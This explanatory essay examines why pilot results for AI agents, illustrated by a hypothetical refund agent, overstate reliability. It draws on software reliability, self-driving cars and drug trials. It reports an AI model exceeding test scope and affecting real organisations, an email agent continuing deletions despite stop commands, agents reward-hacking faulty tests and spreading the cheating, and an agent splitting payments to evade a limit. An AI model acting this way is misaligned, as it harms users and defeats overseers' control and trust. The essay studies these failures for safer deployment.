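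For a pilot, variants matter more than repeats because they would reveal isolated failures sooner. Asking the best five models the same question four times only lowered their scores to between 94% and 98%. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail its close variants, and in most of the question families where the better models made errors, only one question caused them. By the same logic, an agent that correctly handles one claim about a damaged item could still mishandle another that differs only in a detail the company would consider irrelevant.

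The scores themselves don't transfer to agents. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, so the test overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks. It also consists of single questions answered without tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which models may hardly need to do when handling refunds.

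Whether an organisation needs consistency depends on what happens after a failure. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing the measure that defines failure most like the real use does. A coding agent that can run automatic tests and try again needs to succeed only once. A refund agent needs to be right the first time, because paying the right customer on a second try doesn't undo a payment to the wrong one.

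### Failures too rare to test for

A few hundred cases without an incident can rule out an incident rate of 1% or 0.5%. Engineers who build software for aircraft and power plants have long worked with far lower limits, and in the early 1990s several of them argued that testing could never confirm that software met those limits.

A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. It sounds extreme, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They then ask what a tester can conclude if the software runs for some time without failing. For someone with no prior knowledge, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is:

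t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one-half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a tester who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe that many. The refund company's odds are slightly worse because it knows that few of its versions are nearly perfect. After 200 cases without an incident, its chosen version has a 36% chance of getting through the next 200 without one.

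Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

Their numbers are so large partly because a flight computer handles about ten inputs every second. A system that handles only one input a month, but that testers could run at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days of testing. An AI agent falls between these cases, since a company can run many copies on simulated customers at once. But someone still has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

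*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-incident formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only a few million miles without one. If the cars did cause some deaths, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles.

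Later evidence followed this pattern, becoming clear first for the more common kinds of crash. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That is strong evidence about serious and fatal injuries combined, on the mapped city roads where Waymo operates, but weaker evidence about deaths alone, which are rarer.

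The record for a single city can still be too short. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven in Atlanta. A driver no safer than a typical human would have about a 30% chance of covering those miles without such a crash.

Waymo collected these miles with no one at the wheel, so most of the evidence about rare crashes came after the company had widened the cars' permissions. Kalra and Paddock had anticipated that test driving alone could not establish safety beforehand, and called for other ways to demonstrate it and for rules that could change as evidence came in.

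### Can knowledge of the design fill the gap?

The usual reply is that nobody judges a system by its test record alone. Engineers also know how the system works, who built it and how similar ones have performed, and this knowledge can justify more confidence (in statistical terms, a stronger prior) than a short test could.

Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the prior. If testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million, they essentially have to start the test already believing that it does. The refund company would face the same difficulty. Suppose it had good reason to think that its versions' rates follow Beta(2, 1998), which has an average of 0.1%. After 200 clean cases, the expected rate would fall only to 0.09%. Almost all of the confidence would come from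 the prior, so the company would need to justify it very carefully.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can supply such a prior. If a company has used the same method for ten products and all ten met the required standard, a uniform prior still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't. The calculation is the same as for ten clean approvals. It assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

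Mathematical proof can support much stronger conclusions than testing, but only about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining a good development process, proofs and a long test without failures gives more confidence than any of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini still expected the combination to fall well short of justifying confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours.

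Aviation regulators had faced the same problem. The certification guidance for airliner software set no numerical limit on errors because no available method could show with enough confidence that a product met one. It relied instead on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was far too weak a basis for claiming such low failure rates, though they recommended many of the same practices, such as simple designs and small changes to systems that already work well.

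A company can also add a second system to check the first. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of cases and an AI reviewer misses 1% of mistakes, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000 only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss this agent's mistakes than other mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The company therefore has to measure how often the agent and its reviewer fail together, and when that is very rare, it faces the original testing problem again.

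Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate also needed separate protection. The refund company could similarly have its payment system reject any refund above $200, whatever the agent requests. That simple rule is much easier to check than the agent, and it limits the damage from any one mistake. The agent could still make many small wrong payments, but those are common enough for a pilot of reasonable length to measure.

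## Which risks does a pilot leave out?

A pilot leaves out any risk that its conditions don't produce. The refund company's calculations so far assume that the chosen agent will keep doing the same work in the same way, so that only luck could make its record misleading. Widening the agent's permissions usually breaks that assumption, and running the pilot longer under the same conditions doesn't fix the problem.

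### Chance and changed conditions

Let the live rate be the agent's long-run incident rate once it has the wider permission. The gap between this rate and the pilot's result has two parts:

live rate − measured rate = (true rate in pilot − measured rate) + (live rate − true rate in pilot)

The first bracketed term is chance error, which causes regression to the mean and shrinks as the pilot gets longer. The second is the effect of changed conditions, which does not depend on the number of cases in the pilot.

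Suppose the refund company promotes a version whose true rate in the pilot is 0.67%, the figure it should expect after a perfect record. One live case in 20 then turns out to be of a kind that never came up in the pilot, such as a dispute that drags on for weeks, and the agent mishandles 20% of those. The live rate is:

0.95 × 0.67% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.6%

If the company had piloted this version on a million cases, it would have measured almost exactly 0.67%, but the live rate would still be 1.6%. Moving the result towards the group average doesn't solve the problem either. The company uses the spread of the pilot results to decide how far to move it, and the long disputes affected none of those results. To measure the second bracket directly, the company would need trial runs under the wider permission.

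Conditions can also become easier after a pilot. A company that pilots an agent only on its hardest claims should see it do better on ordinary ones. But organisations tend to begin with simple cases, small volumes and a person watching, so conditions more often become harder.

### The reviewer's part in the record

A record made under review measures the agent and the reviewer together, unless the organisation also counts the incidents that the reviewer stopped. The refund company does count them, but it could easily have counted only the wrong payments that reached customers. If the agent proposes a wrong payment in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 95% of them, 0.1% of cases end in a wrong payment. A pilot of 200 cases that counted only those payments would have an 82% chance of recording no incidents. Without the reviewers, customers would receive 20 times as many wrong payments.

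An agent that gets 10% of cases wrong would also produce a rate of 0.1% if reviewers caught 99% of its mistakes. The company can't tell from the payments alone which of the two agents it has, even though one is five times as dangerous as the other without review.

Counting stopped incidents works only if reviewers record all of them. If a reviewer corrects an amount without logging it, or tells the agent to reread the policy before it proposes anything, an incident goes uncounted.

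When a reviewer corrects each step of a long task as it happens, the agent starts the next step from the right place, so the pilot doesn't show how the agent copes with its own earlier mistakes. Without those corrections, errors can build up. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, as saying that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 of them.

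When a person reviews every case, as in the refund pilot, the pilot also provides no evidence of how well the agent can tell when to ask for help. Once the agent pays refunds on its own, it has to notice unusual cases and pass them to a person.

### When the next job needs different skills

Employers face a similar problem when they promote someone to a job with different duties, as in Lazear's example of professors who become deans. Benson, Li and Shue studied this problem in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using sales records from 2005 to 2011 for 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms, 1,553 of whom became managers. Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues was associated with a 32% higher chance of promotion in a given month.

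Benson and colleagues then measured the new managers' performance by comparing what the same subordinates sold under different managers, so that nobody got credit for inheriting a strong team. Managers who had sold twice as much as other new managers before promotion had subordinates who each sold about 6% less.

Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because it would bring the best sellers closer to the others but not below them. Even if sales records were pure luck, the best sellers would manage as well as the others on average.

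Selection could explain some of it, though. A firm that promotes a weak seller has probably seen other strengths in that person, while a strong seller may get the job on sales alone, so the 6% figure doesn't show that good sellers in general make bad managers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting many workers that month. Among them, the top third of sellers still made worse managers than the bottom third, which suggests that firms had set a lower standard for strong sellers. Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting purely on managerial potential would have made the average manager 30% better.

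The firms weren't necessarily making a mistake, because the hope of promotion may have kept the whole sales force working hard. AI agents don't need that incentive, so this reason doesn't apply to a company choosing between versions of an agent. The study is about people and supports the point about agents only by analogy. But it suggests that the refund company should base its choice on something closer to the new job, such as how often each version asks for help when the policy doesn't cover a case.

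### Actions the pilot didn't allow

Wider permissions also let an agent do things it had no opportunity or reason to do before. Suppose the company lets its agent pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. The agent could then settle a customer's valid $500 claim at once by splitting it into three smaller payments. This way of breaking policy exists only because of the limit, which was supposed to make the agent safer. The pilot had no limit to get around, so no version of the agent ever split a payment.

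Giving an agent access to new systems can matter more than setting a new limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

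On a closed network, the same tendencies could not have harmed anyone outside, so a tester who counted only outside harm would have recorded none. The nine runs don't give an incident rate for ordinary use, because they covered one kind of security challenge and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

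### An agent that met a larger inbox

Sometimes the permission stays the same and only the amount of work grows. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had started deleting her email. She had been trying it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where it worked well.

She then gave it access to her real inbox. In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software replaces the earlier part of an overlong session with a shorter summary. Yue reported that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

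A screenshot shows that Yue then told the agent to stop several times over about three minutes, while it kept running commands. One command was meant to trash all mail older than 15 February except what was on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue doesn't say in her posts how much mail she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of messages, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Asked whether she had been deliberately testing the agent's guardrails, Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

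If Yue's explanation is right, she would have learned almost nothing about this failure from more weeks with the toy inbox. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1%, but only for similar sessions. The toy inbox was presumably too small to make a session long enough for compaction, so none of her sessions with it tested for this failure.

The agent also had the technical ability to delete mail from the start, and only a sentence in its instructions told it to wait. If the mail software had refused to delete anything without Yue's approval, losing that sentence would have done much less damage. A refund agent could lose part of the refund policy in the same way if it handles one claim at a time in the pilot but later works through a whole day's claims in one session.

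This account shows how a trial can go well for weeks without including the condition that matters. It is one person's report of one evening, so it can't establish how often such failures happen.

### Agents that learn from each other's mistakes

A company that gives a refund agent wider permissions will probably run many copies of it, which may read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects agents that mostly follow the rules when they work alone. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

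Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same OpenAI model into teams. Each team shared a file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

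Some of that difference could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat might tempt the others too. Vaid therefore planted the cheats in later experiments and varied how many the agents saw. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for one older OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for a newer one.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Even with an excellent reviewer, cheating can therefore spread if rejected work stays where other agents can read it.

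The effect depended on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

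Vaid's results show that a team of agents can behave very differently from a single agent in a pilot. Someone who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have measured a rate of about 7% and had no reason to expect the team's 94%. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. For the refund company, that would mean letting the copies in its pilot look up how earlier claims ended, including a few that someone approved by mistake.

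### Harmless, or unable to do harm?

An agent may also have a clean record because it couldn't have caused the harm. A refund agent that has never leaked a customer's bank details may be careful with them, or may never have had access to them. The difference becomes important only when the agent's permissions widen.

The same uncertainty affects judgements about the most advanced models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment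 training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's argument without testing the models themselves.

An AI system that is safe only because its capabilities are limited does not stay safe once they grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, that of AI systems automating AI research. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk there was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

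A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### When the agent or its surroundings change

A pilot record covers only the version of the agent that was tested. If the refund company later replaces the underlying model or edits the instructions, it has a different agent, even if the name and permissions stay the same.

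Small edits to an agent's instructions can affect safety. Vaid traced much of the early cheating in the teams to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence, four cheated. The sentence was true and didn't relax any rule, so a company could easily have added it after a pilot without thinking it affected safety.

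*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. The refund company's record could be accurate and still not apply to the agent it is now running. Shajari says earlier permission can become inappropriate after changes such as those to an agent's model, prompt, tools or stored memory. Some agents rewrite their own notes and skills as they work, so such changes can happen without anyone editing the agent.

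Repeating the whole pilot after every corrected spelling mistake would be unreasonable, so an organisation needs to decide after which changes the pilot's results would still apply. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a specified scope. The refund company could write down its own scope before the pilot, which might include new product names in the instructions but not a new model.

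Evidence can also stop applying even if nobody has changed the agent. Shajari's example is a trading agent that earned its authority under assumptions about market volatility and how easily it could buy and sell. A severe disruption makes those assumptions false while the model, strategy and tools stay the same. For the refund agent, the equivalent might be a product recall, when thousands of customers make a kind of claim that was rare in the pilot.

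## What happened to drugs that looked good in small trials?

Drugs that look good in small trials usually look less good in larger ones, and a few turn out to be dangerous. Drug companies test many candidates in small trials, take the most promising ones further and publish much of what happens next, so we can see how often early success holds up. For cancer drugs, researchers have also compared the same treatment's results before and after it was selected for further testing.

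### How a drug moves through trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after three phases of trials in people. Its report *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes the purpose and typical size of each phase. The last column below comes from a study by BIO, a biotechnology trade association, with the research firms Informa and QLS. The study covers 12,728 phase transitions (a drug's move from one stage to the next) between 2011 and 2020.

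| Stage | Who takes part | Main purpose | Share of drugs that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 80 people, usually healthy | Check that the drug isn't too toxic and how the body handles it | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients | Look for signs that it works, choose a dose, find short-term side effects | 29% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 58% |
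| Regulatory review | Nobody new | Decide whether to approve the drug | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I would reach approval, which was 7.9%.

Each move is like widening an agent's permissions. The company sees how the drug does in a few people under close observation, then decides whether to give it to more people for longer. Conditions also get harder. Phase II patients generally don't have other diseases that might obscure the drug's effect, while Phase III patients are more like the people who will eventually take it. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* (Mann, Felker and colleagues, 2025) adds that Phase II trials usually take place at fewer sites in fewer parts of the world.

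Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates in drug trials were the same as a year earlier. At small companies, drugs developed with the help of AI passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for comparable drugs, but did no better than those drugs in Phase II. This is still an improvement overall, because if the additional drugs passing Phase I had been weak, the Phase II rate would have fallen. However, the group was small, and too few of its drugs had completed Phase III to compare.

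### Why a high failure rate proves little

More than 40% of the drugs that looked good enough to advance to Phase III got no further. This could be regression to the mean, but the transition rates alone don't prove it.

A transition rate measures how often companies move drugs to the next phase, and companies also drop drugs because money runs out or a competitor gets there first. Phase III trials often set a harder test too, such as whether patients live longer instead of whether a blood test improves. Even if a company's estimates are accurate, many of its drugs can fail. If it knowingly develops drugs that each have a 50% chance of working, about half of them will fail.

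The rates can also hide regression to the mean. A drug that cut deaths by 40% in Phase II and by 20% in Phase III would count as a success, even though the first trial had overstated its benefit by a factor of two.

Useless drugs must often pass Phase II trials by luck, given how companies design the trials. Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2023), in *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, reviewed 186 cancer trials with a median of 100 patients. About a quarter were designed with a 10% chance that a useless drug would pass, and most with at least an 80% chance that a useful one would. If one in five drugs entering such trials works, then out of 100 drugs, 16 of the 20 useful ones would pass, and so would 8 of the 80 useless ones. A third of the drugs that passed would be useless, even without any change in patients or measurements.

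Some researchers also relax the standard after seeing the result. Only a third of the trials met their main goal, but 60% of the papers drew a positive conclusion. Of the 119 trials that clearly missed their goal, 46 had positive write-ups, often because they emphasised a secondary outcome. The refund company would do the same if its chosen version missed the incident threshold and someone argued for promoting it because it was fast.

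### The same treatment in a second trial

Trials that test the same treatment twice give better evidence. *Comparison of Outcomes of Phase II Studies and Subsequent Randomized Control Studies* (Zia, Siu and colleagues, 2005) examined 181 Phase III trials of chemotherapy for advanced cancers, 43 of which used exactly the same regimen as an earlier Phase II study. Only 12 of the 43 were positive. In 81% of the 43, the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount, was lower than in Phase II. The average drop across all 43 was 12.9 percentage points.

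If Phase II results had been unbiased and had not affected which treatments went on to Phase III, about half of the response rates would have been higher in Phase III than in Phase II, and half lower. But researchers rarely run a Phase III trial of a treatment that did badly in Phase II, so the comparison contains mostly treatments with good Phase II results.

Zia offered several explanations besides luck, according to Healio's *Success of phase-2 trials not accurate predictor of phase-3 trial outcome* (2006). Doctors may have unintentionally enrolled healthier patients in the early studies. Phase III trials more often had independent experts review the scans, and newer scanners may have shown that some tumours had shrunk less than they would have appeared to on older ones.

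Zia also pointed out that Phase II studies tend to count only the patients whom doctors could assess, while Phase III trials count everyone who enrolled. Suppose 60 patients start a treatment, 10 drop out before their second scan and 25 of the rest respond. The response rate is 50% if the dropouts are excluded and 42% if they are counted. An agent's pilot can overstate success in the same way if reviewers leave out cases that timed out or that a person had to take over.

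Liang, Wu and colleagues (2019) later removed some of these differences in *Comparison of treatment effect from randomised controlled phase II trials* by using only Phase II trials that randomly assigned patients to a treatment or control group. Healthier patients would then improve the results of both groups, not just the treated one. They found 57 pairs of Phase II and Phase III trials that tested the same treatment for the same cancer in the same setting.

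Liang and colleagues compared hazard ratios from Phase II and Phase III trials. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for survival means that, at any given time, treated patients are dying at 80% of the rate of the control group. On average, the Phase II hazard ratio for survival was 0.73 times the Phase III one. A drug that really reduced the death rate by 10% (a hazard ratio of 0.9) would therefore have appeared to reduce it by about 34% (0.66) in a typical Phase II trial. The average was almost the same, 0.74, for the time until the cancer grew or the patient died.

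Only 15 of the 57 Phase III trials were positive. A positive Phase II trial was the only predictor of a positive Phase III trial, so companies were right to prefer the drugs with better early results. But they should have expected less from those drugs, just as the refund company should expect less from the version it chose.

Liang and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of luck from the effects of the remaining differences between the trials. In Haslam and colleagues' more recent sample, for example, 82% of Phase II trials were open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was getting the new drug. Knowing this can affect judgements such as whether a tumour has grown.

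### When the early trial measured something easier

The FDA's 22 cases are products that did well in Phase II or a similar early test and then did poorly in a larger trial. Fourteen were not shown to work, one had a safety problem, and seven had both problems. The FDA picked them from a larger pool to cover many kinds of product and disease, so they help show how this happens but not how often.

In several cases, the early trial measured a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, instead of patients' health. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in Phase II. It did the same in a Phase III trial with more than 15,000 people, but those who took it were 25% more likely to have a heart attack, stroke or similar event and 58% more likely to die.

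Semagacestat was meant to slow Alzheimer's disease by reducing a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In Phase II, patients took it for 14 weeks and the level of the protein in their blood fell. In Phase III, which was supposed to last 18 months, patients on the drug ended up with worse thinking and daily functioning than patients on a placebo, and had at least twice the risk of skin cancer. Eli Lilly ended the trial early.

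A biomarker can also understate a drug's benefit. Mann and colleagues describe two trials in which empagliflozin, a drug for heart failure, had no effect on a common blood marker. In larger trials that followed, it reduced the combined risk of cardiovascular death and hospital admission for heart failure.

The refund company could make a similar mistake if it judged its pilot by customer ratings. An agent that paid every claim, valid or not, would probably get excellent ratings. Adding more cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because customer ratings don't measure whether the claims were valid.

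### Stopping while the results look good

Researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment already seems to work. This adds another form of selection, because they are more likely to stop when luck has pushed the result up.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk (a relative risk of 0.8), the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction (0.57). For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

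The gap was largest when a stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After accounting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that the gap did not clearly depend on whether the researchers had followed a formal stopping rule.

Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* that a trial's own results determine whether it stops early. Comparing trials that stopped early with those that continued is therefore like moving the patients who recovered into the treatment group afterwards and then concluding that the treatment works. In a separate letter, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that early stopping creates little bias when all trials are considered together, including those that continued. They thought implausibly large effects should be adjusted downwards whether or not the trial stopped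 early.

Bassler and colleagues replied that the stopped trials still looked too good when compared with all the trials together, with a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71. The true exaggeration is probably between the two. The critics were right that the comparison behind the 0.71 figure partly creates the difference it measures. But someone who has only the stopped trial to go on will still tend to expect too much, and a company that ends a pilot because it is going well is in the same position.

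In the refund example, suppose the company passes any version with a measured incident rate of at most 1%. A version with a true rate of 2% has a 24% chance of passing if the company looks only once, after 200 cases. If the company checks after every 50 cases and passes the version the first time the measured rate is low enough, the chance rises to 53%. More than a third of such versions would pass at the first check because they had no incidents in the first 50 cases.

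There can be a strong reason to stop a drug trial early, because continuing means withholding from the control group a treatment that may save lives. A company that pilots a refund agent will rarely have as strong a reason to stop its pilot early.

### Olaratumab

Olaratumab is a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers of muscle, fat and similar tissues. Eli Lilly tested it in a Phase II trial of 133 patients. All of them received doxorubicin, a standard chemotherapy drug, and those who also received olaratumab lived almost a year longer. In October 2016 the FDA gave olaratumab accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence while a larger trial checks the benefit.

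The larger trial found almost no difference. *Effect of Doxorubicin Plus Olaratumab vs Doxorubicin Plus Placebo on Survival* (2020) covers 509 patients at 110 sites in 25 countries. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving olaratumab.

| | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 133 | 509 |
| Median survival with olaratumab | 26.5 months | 20.4 months |
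| Median survival without it | 14.7 months | 19.7 months |
| Difference | 11.8 months | 0.7 months |

Patients on olaratumab lived six months less in Phase III than in Phase II, and patients without it lived five months longer. Almost half of the lost benefit came from the control group, which had done unusually badly in Phase II. A company that compares a new agent with its current one should watch for this, since the new agent can look better just because the current one had bad luck during the test.

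In addition, the main outcome of the Phase II trial was the time until the cancer grew or the patient died, rather than survival. That time increased by only two and a half months. When one of several outcomes in a trial is spectacular, people naturally talk about that one, but it is also the most likely to be partly due to chance.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the original result was luck, because the two trials may have had different mixtures of the dozens of types of sarcoma, and the Phase II trial was open-label. But with only 133 patients, chance alone could have produced a large part of the difference.

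*FDA, EMA Say Olaratumab Should Not Be Given to New Patients* (Columbus, 2019) reported the regulators' advice in January 2019, a little over two years after the approval. Lilly later took the drug off the market, according to OncLive's *Olaratumab to Be Withdrawn From Market, Access Program Planned*. The Phase III trial had already begun when the FDA approved olaratumab. If Lilly had started it only after the approval, patients would probably have received an ineffective drug for longer.

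### Harms that appeared after approval

Most of these comparisons are about whether a drug works. The harms that doctors discover only after approval are a closer parallel for an organisation that wants to know whether an agent is safe.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. A significant safety problem emerged later for 32% of them. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications over a median of 11.7 years. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and those that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

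These drugs had passed much stricter tests than most AI agents face. But according to The Hospitalist, most trials that support an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a particular harm in 1,000 patients rules out only rates above about 0.3%. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of including no cases, and even a trial of 3,000 has a 74% chance. If a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

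Harms that are also common without the drug can be even harder to find. Suppose 1% of patients not taking the drug would have a heart attack during a trial, and the drug raises this to 1.25%. Nobody can tell which heart attacks the drug caused, so researchers have to compare groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, they would need about 28,000 patients in each group. In a million patients, the drug would cause 2,500 extra heart attacks.

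Some harms also take longer to develop than a trial lasts, so adding patients won't reveal them. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them after approval, with the first action coming a median of 2.2 years later. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the drug's list of warnings, so 36 of 52 isn't comparable with the 32% for new drugs in general. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

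Small trials can even point in the wrong direction. Clot-dissolving drugs, which doctors can give as a quick injection or a slow infusion, can cause dangerous bleeding in the brain. Phase II trials suggested that injections caused less of this bleeding than infusions, but Phase III trials suggested that they caused more. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* argues that the two sets of trials didn't conflict. The Phase II results varied so much that they were compatible with anything from a 95% reduction in the odds of bleeding to almost a fourfold increase in the next trial.

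The figures on later safety problems show that a drug can pass every required trial and still have a serious harm that the trials were too small or too short to find. They don't measure regression to the mean, because they count only bad surprises. A drug that turns out safer than expected gets no warning, so it isn't counted.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Liang and colleagues' ratio of 0.73 measures how far early trials of cancer drugs exaggerated a benefit, so it can't be used to estimate how far pilots exaggerate an agent's safety. Each organisation has to work that out from its own pilots.

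Early results are in some ways easier to rely on for drugs than for AI agents, because a drug's molecule stays the same between Phase II and Phase III. An agent may have a new model or new instructions by the time of its wider release. Unlike a drug, it can also find ways around its limits, such as splitting a large refund into smaller ones that each fall under the limit.

Drug companies also have to satisfy a regulator, and their larger trials usually have a control group and a main outcome chosen in advance. But many organisations that pilot an agent will choose the measure, run the pilot and judge the result themselves. If results often shrink even with a drug trial's safeguards, an informal pilot deserves at least as much caution.

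Agents are easier to test than drugs in some ways. The refund company can run its agent on thousands of old or simulated claims in an afternoon, whereas a Phase III trial takes years and exposes patients to risk. The company can also easily retest a version it rejected, while a drug company that abandons a drug seldom finds out whether it would have worked. And someone can tell whether a single refund was an incident by checking it against the written policy, but a doctor often can't tell whether a drug caused a particular heart attack.

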